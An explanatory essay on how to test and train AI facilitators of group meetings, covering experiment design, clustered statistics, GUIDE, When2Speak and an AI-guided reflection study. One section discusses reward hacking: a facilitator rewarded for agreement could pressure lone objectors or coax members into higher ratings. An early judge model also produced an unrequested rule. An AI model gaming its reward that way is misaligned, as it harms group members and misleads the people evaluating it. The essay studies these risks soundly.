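An experiment can show whether a group did better with an AI than it would have without one, which one member's thumbs up can't. Suppose a company has 130 teams of five, and each team meets every quarter to split £50,000 between training, equipment and travel. The company wants to know whether an AI facilitator would improve these meetings.

### An experiment with budget meetings

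The company should randomly assign half the teams to meet with the AI and half to meet without it. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals because the members of a team share one discussion. If every team had the AI, the company would credit the AI with gains that came from talking alone, which accounted for nearly all of the rise in agreement in the charity study.

Parisi and colleagues left human facilitators out of that study, partly because organisations rarely pay someone to facilitate a five-minute chat. A company that already pays people to run its budget meetings would also want to test teams with a human facilitator.

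The company should keep four kinds of record apart, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

| Record | In the budget meeting |
|---|---|
| The result | How close members' private budgets are before and after, and whether the agreed budget covers costs the company has already committed to |
| What the team decided | The shares for training, equipment and travel |
| Who took part | Each member's messages and words, and whose proposals the others took up |
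| How people felt | Private ratings of the budget, of being heard and of the AI |

The second record is used to detect whether the AI steers teams' decisions. If teams with the AI give training 30% of the money on average and the others give it 36%, the AI has probably influenced the split. The company should choose its main measure before the first meeting, because if it picks from a dozen afterwards, one will probably look good by chance.

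Because a mean can hide one very unhappy member, the company should also report the lowest rating and the spread. It can average each team's lowest rating across teams if the teams are the same size, since a bigger team is more likely to include someone unhappy. A small spread can mean that everyone is equally unhappy, as when all five members of a team rate its budget 2.

Some teams will lose a member partway through. Excluding those teams, as Parisi and colleagues did, is reasonable in an online experiment, but in a workplace people might walk out because of the AI. The company should report how many teams lost a member in each condition, and it could count an abandoned meeting as a failure.

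Three months later, the company can compare what each team spent with what it agreed to spend, and ask members privately whether they still support the budget. Some may have said yes only to end the meeting, then worked around the budget. A later check would also show whether people still want the AI once it is no longer new, which Parisi and colleagues say only longer studies can settle.

Each team produces one budget, so for results like agreement the sample size is the number of teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the standard formula gives

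2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.5)² ≈ 63 teams in each condition

The company's 130 teams are just enough. A smaller company could have each team meet once with the AI and once without, in random order. If a team's results in the two quarters correlate at 0.5, 32 teams would be enough. But teams that meet with the AI first might carry habits from that meeting into the next one.

### Why members' ratings are not independent

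Five people who sat through the same argument and got the same budget will tend to give similar ratings, so ratings from 650 employees are not 650 separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-group correlation. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, a review of medical trials, defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. If differences between teams account for 40% of the total variance in ratings, the correlation is 0.4.

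The design effect is the factor by which this likeness raises the number of people a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-group correlation

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation between ratings within a group, where m is the number of people in each group. With 675 people in groups of three and a correlation of 0.4, it is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so the 675 ratings give as much information as 675 / 1.8 = 375 independent ones. The correct margin of error is therefore about a third wider (√1.8 ≈ 1.34) than the one an analyst would get by treating the ratings as independent, and an analyst who used the narrower margin could mistake chance for an effect.

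Making groups larger helps little. At a correlation of 0.4, a group of three provides as much information as 1.7 independent people, a group of 20 as much as 2.3, and no group can provide more than 2.5. This is why *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) advises researchers to focus more on the number of groups than on their size.

A correlation of 0.4 is high for some fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the same 675 ratings would carry as much information as 482 independent ones. But students in a seminar share a teacher without having to make a joint decision. The ratings of people who have just settled a budget together may be much more alike, so the company should estimate the correlation from its own pilot meetings. The formula also assumes that different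 groups try each condition. When the same groups try both, whatever is constant about a group cancels out of the comparison.

### Learning from real conversations

In principle, a developer could train a facilitator directly on results like these. The developer would run many meetings, score each group at the end, subtract the average score of similar groups that met without the AI, and train the model to write more messages like those it wrote in meetings that went well.

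A whole meeting yields a single score, which depends mostly on the people in it and gives little information about which message helped. Groups are also expensive. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, paid 432 people $15 each, or $6,480 before bonuses, and obtained 144 group results for each of three tasks. The same money would buy a great many ordinary comparisons of two responses.

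GUIDE, a system published in October 2026, works around the shortage by learning written rules from 432 text conversations instead of retraining the model. Each of the 144 groups of three discussed a contested policy, negotiated over up to $10 of real money, and tried to agree on a charity. An AI facilitator followed instructions that the researchers had written for each task.

The rulebook starts empty. A language model reads ten conversations at a time, along with the participants' ratings, their comments and the groups' results, and draws lessons from them. Another model turns the lessons into rules or edits existing ones. The facilitator is then tested twice on the same moments from other conversations, once with the old rulebook and once with the new. Each time, it decides whether to speak and what to write, and cites the rules it used. A judge model picks the better action, and its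 reasons determine which cited rules get credit or blame. After 30 cycles, the rulebook had 53 rules.

Much therefore depends on the judge. To build it, Liu and colleagues had 20 people compare pairs of possible actions at 50 moments, with four votes on each. The judge's first version matched their votes poorly, and it led the system to write a rule that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of messages, which none of the 20 had asked for. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions after studying where its verdicts differed from the votes. It then matched the majority verdict, counting split votes as ties, at 80% of the moments. They seem to have used the same 50 moments to improve the judge and to test it, so it may do worse on new ones.

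The voters were onlookers who read part of a transcript and said which action they preferred. The process uses group results only as material for a model to read while it looks for lessons. Individual approval again decides which rules are kept, but here it comes from people outside the group.

### How the learned rules did with new groups

On 736 moments from held-out conversations, the judge preferred the learned facilitator's action to the original one 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. But the same judge had shaped the rules. In a better test, the researchers used the rulebook with 154 new groups and compared them with the original 144.

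| Live conversations | Researchers' instructions | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfortable speaking (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Group was productive (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Negotiations that reached a deal | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Deals in which the shares added up | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Words from the AI per conversation | 203 | 144 |

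The drop in friction is the clearest improvement, and the AI achieved it while writing less. All three group results were slightly worse, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The figures are compatible with a fall of 12 percentage points in agreement on a charity and 17 points in deals that added up, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the learned rules preserved performance is too strong. Deals with simple slips, such as dividing $10 into shares that came to $9, rose from 3 in 130 to 12 in 138. This could be chance, given how many results the researchers tested, but a facilitator that writes less would have fewer opportunities to catch such mistakes.

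Participants also rated the learned facilitator 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive. The new participants had been more sceptical of AI facilitation beforehand, but a gap of about 0.2 points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. People who had expected a lot from the AI and were disappointed tended to be in conversations where it spoke least. As in the charity study, participants seem to have given credit for work they could see.

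Liu and colleagues report that members of the same group gave more similar ratings for friction, safety and comfort, which they interpret as greater fairness. That may be right, but average friction also moved closer to 1, the bottom of the scale, which left less room for ratings to differ. The researchers use the same reasoning to explain why ratings of the AI became more spread out as their average fell. Members also disagreed slightly more than before about whether their group had been productive.

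The comparison wasn't randomised, since the two sets of groups took part at different times. Every group had an AI, so the comparison can't show whether either facilitator was better than none. None of the tasks had a right answer, so they couldn't reveal whether one of the learned rules leads groups to wrong answers. Under that rule, the facilitator doesn't probe for hidden disagreement when a group converges quickly and enthusiastically, because participants had seen such probing as stirring up conflict. In a hidden profile where everyone arrives favouring the same wrong option, the group could then settle on it unchallenged. Under other rules, the facilitator does question early agreement that nobody has explained, so the risk depends heavily on how well it can tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

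### Rewarding a model for staying silent

Several of GUIDE's most successful rules concern when not to speak. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on that choice. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 conversations among two to six people and an AI, based on questions from Yahoo Answers. Each training example contains up to eight recent messages and a label showing whether the AI spoke next or stayed silent. In 86% of the times it spoke, nobody had addressed it by name, so a model has to infer from context that help would be welcome.

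The researchers began by training models to imitate the labels. They then trained one of them, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward:

reward = accuracy + timing + type − λ × false interruption

Accuracy is +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Timing adds or subtracts up to 0.1, so that speaking slightly early is penalized less. Type adds 0.3 if the model speaks at the right moment and for the right kind of reason, such as correcting a fact. The number λ sets an extra penalty for speaking when the label is silence. At λ = 0.5, the model loses 1.5 points for interrupting and 1 point for missing a chance to help, before the timing adjustment.

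The AI should stay silent at about 87% of the moments in the test. The error rates below are averaged over three training runs for the rewarded model.

| Per 1,000 moments | Before training | After imitation | After reward (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke when it should have | 113 | 62 | 106 |
| Missed a chance to help | 17 | 68 | 24 |
| Interrupted | 636 | 38 | 197 |

Imitation training stopped the model's constant interruptions but made it speak too rarely. Training with the reward restored most of the missed help but also led to five times as many interruptions, even though the reward penalised interruptions more heavily than missed help. Nama and colleagues attribute this partly to the training batches, where the model should have spoken in half the examples, compared with about an eighth in the test. They suggest raising the confidence threshold for speaking.

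They also argue that the rewarded model is preferable wherever a missed contribution does more harm than an occasional interruption. But the model would interrupt so often that people in a budget meeting, for example, would soon mute it. In 1,000 moments it would speak 303 times, and about two-thirds of those contributions would be unwelcome by the dataset's own labels.

The reward measures agreement with a script that another model wrote, not a group result or anyone's approval, and no people took part in the tests. The work shows that developers can train a model's timing and choose which kind of error it makes, but they would need to test with real groups to find out which choice leads to better meetings.

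### An AI that leaves before the discussion

An AI can avoid interrupting a discussion by helping people before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an October 2026 experiment in which Google DeepMind tested this with 1,173 people in the United States. Participants spent seven minutes reflecting on a policy with a chatbot, answering similar questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three for up to ten minutes, with no AI present.

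The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and help people separate what they knew from what they assumed, but didn't train it on any outcome. One participant supported making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, and later how it fitted with the participant's view that health comes before wealth. The participant noticed that the requirement was circular, because people need their health to work but would need work to keep their health cover. In the group, the participant said the policy might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work.

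The main measure was each group's average score across its discussion. A model scored each relevant message on criteria such as how fully it justified a claim and how it treated opposing arguments. The chatbot improved these scores almost entirely in groups whose members disagreed, where they were 0.38 standard deviations higher than with the video.

A survey after the discussion would have missed most of this. By then, people who had used the chatbot did not differ significantly from those who had watched the video in certainty, understanding of the policy or empathy for opponents. The group measure improved while individual reports stayed about level, the reverse of what happened when people in the charity study chose their favourite facilitator.

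Gemma 4 both coached the participants and scored their discussions, so it may have favoured the kind of argument it had encouraged. Its scores for the groups correlated at 0.88 with those of another Google model, and its scores for 89 messages correlated at 0.70 with human ratings, which is reassuring. But on respect for the people a policy affects, the human and AI scores were almost unrelated.

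The experiment had no right answer to check against, so it can't show whether better arguments led to better decisions. The experiment also measured how much people changed their minds, to check whether the chatbot had steered them. The overall amount was about the same in each condition, but for people who had used the chatbot, more of the change came before the discussion. This makes a large push from the AI less likely, though the chatbot could still have influenced which reasons people brought to the discussion.

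### When the measure becomes the target

A measure of group results can be a good test but a poor training target. For example, a model rewarded for agreement will learn whatever produces agreement, including pressuring the last person still objecting.

*AI Tour Meeting*, the simulation in which language models negotiate a travel itinerary, shows that groups can usually reach agreement and still leave some members dissatisfied. When the travellers' preferences conflicted, 94% of meetings ended in consensus, but 17 of 150 travellers (11.3%) had satisfaction scores of 4 or lower out of 10, compared with one of 150 when preferences were aligned. The traveller described earlier, who ended with a score of 3, gave in after the others kept rejecting her proposals and one of them urged her to wrap up. A reward for agreement would rate that meeting as highly as another in which a traveller noticed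 that someone's proposals kept failing and wrote a new one that included what that person wanted.

It is just as easy to equalise turns in the wrong way, by pressing silent members to type something or cutting off the person who knows most. The simulation also had meetings in which the travellers spoke in strict rotation, but equal turns did not give them equal influence. When preferences conflicted, the first speaker's proposals succeeded less often than the others', probably because later speakers had already heard the objections.

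Even a measure of good argument can reward the wrong thing. The scoring scheme in the reflection experiment gives extra points for praising an opposing argument, so a model trained on it could coach people to open every objection with a compliment. In the open discussions used for GUIDE, participants earned $2 for sending at least six messages of more than five words, which they could do without saying anything useful.

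Developers could make such shortcuts harder by rewarding agreement only when every member's private rating of the decision meets a set minimum. This follows the same logic as searching for a statement that the least satisfied member can accept. Someone other than the AI facilitator should collect the ratings, so that it can't coax people into raising them. Keeping at least one measure out of training also helps. If agreement rises while that measure falls, the model has probably found a shortcut.

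### Practising on simulated groups

Simulated groups are appealing for training a facilitator because they are inexpensive to run and a developer can replay the same moment with a different message. A real group can't repeat a meeting under the same conditions because its members would remember the first one.

The travellers in *AI Tour Meeting* behaved plausibly in some respects. They talked for longer when their preferences conflicted, and found it harder to please everyone. But the results depended on which model played them. In the same 50 meetings, where preferences partly overlapped, travellers played by Qwen3.5-9B always reached consensus, while those played by GPT-5.4 mini did so 80% of the time. A facilitator trained with the Qwen travellers would hardly ever encounter a group that stayed divided. A model also supplied the satisfaction scores, so the evidence that travellers were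 unhappy is only one model's estimate of another's satisfaction.

Liu and colleagues chose human conversations for this reason, citing studies in which groups of language models behaved differently from groups of people and didn't capture how conflicts develop. Simulated colleagues don't have to keep working together, and they don't go quiet after their boss speaks unless they are instructed to. Simulations are still useful for finding crude faults, such as a facilitator announcing an agreement the group hasn't reached. A facilitator that passes should then be tested with real groups and compared with a condition without AI before anyone concludes that it helps.

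### Who decides what counts as success

A budget meeting has no correct answer to score the result against. One team may need a quick decision because a supplier's offer ends on Friday, while another has had two bitter quarters and mostly needs a budget that nobody resents. A facilitator that saves the first team half an hour could serve the second very badly.

Professional mediators disagree about this too. Liu and colleagues describe some traditions that aim to settle competing interests and others that aim to help each side feel capable and recognised. The people who judged GUIDE's actions had no common standard either, and two of them judging the same choice agreed only 47% of the time.

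A developer can make a system's aim adjustable. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built a restaurant recommender that applies six welfare rules to a group's ratings. One rule picks the restaurant with the highest total rating, and another picks the one whose lowest rating from any member is highest. A language model trained on people's judgements predicts how fair each rule's choice would seem, how satisfied the members would be and whether they would agree on it. Whoever sets up the system decides which of these predictions it should maximise.

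In a test with 284 people, the system's choices received the highest average score for expected agreement. But the groups were invented, and the participants were outsiders guessing how the members would feel. The system learned what outsiders consider a fair dinner, which may differ from the diners' own views.

The members have a better claim to choose the aim, since they know why they are meeting and have to live with the result. Before the budget meeting, each could privately rank speed, fairness between projects, hearing objections in full and staying within last year's spending. The facilitator would then work towards the team's combined ranking, and the company would judge the facilitator by whether the team got what it asked for. The team has to choose beforehand because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they wanted the result they got.

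The problem of combining preferences remains, because the team now has to agree on a measure as well as a budget. Four members who want to finish early could outvote the one whose project is at risk. A company can limit the damage by guaranteeing some things whatever the team chooses, such as a private way to object and a minimum acceptable rating for every member. It also has to represent the interests of people who aren't in the discussion, such as the trainees whose course the team might cut.

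If every team picks its own measure, the company can't easily compare them. It could record agreement, the shares of the budget, participation and the lowest rating for all 130 teams, along with each team's own aim. It might then find that a facilitator helps teams that want a full hearing and hinders those that want to finish quickly, and it could offer the facilitator only to the first group.
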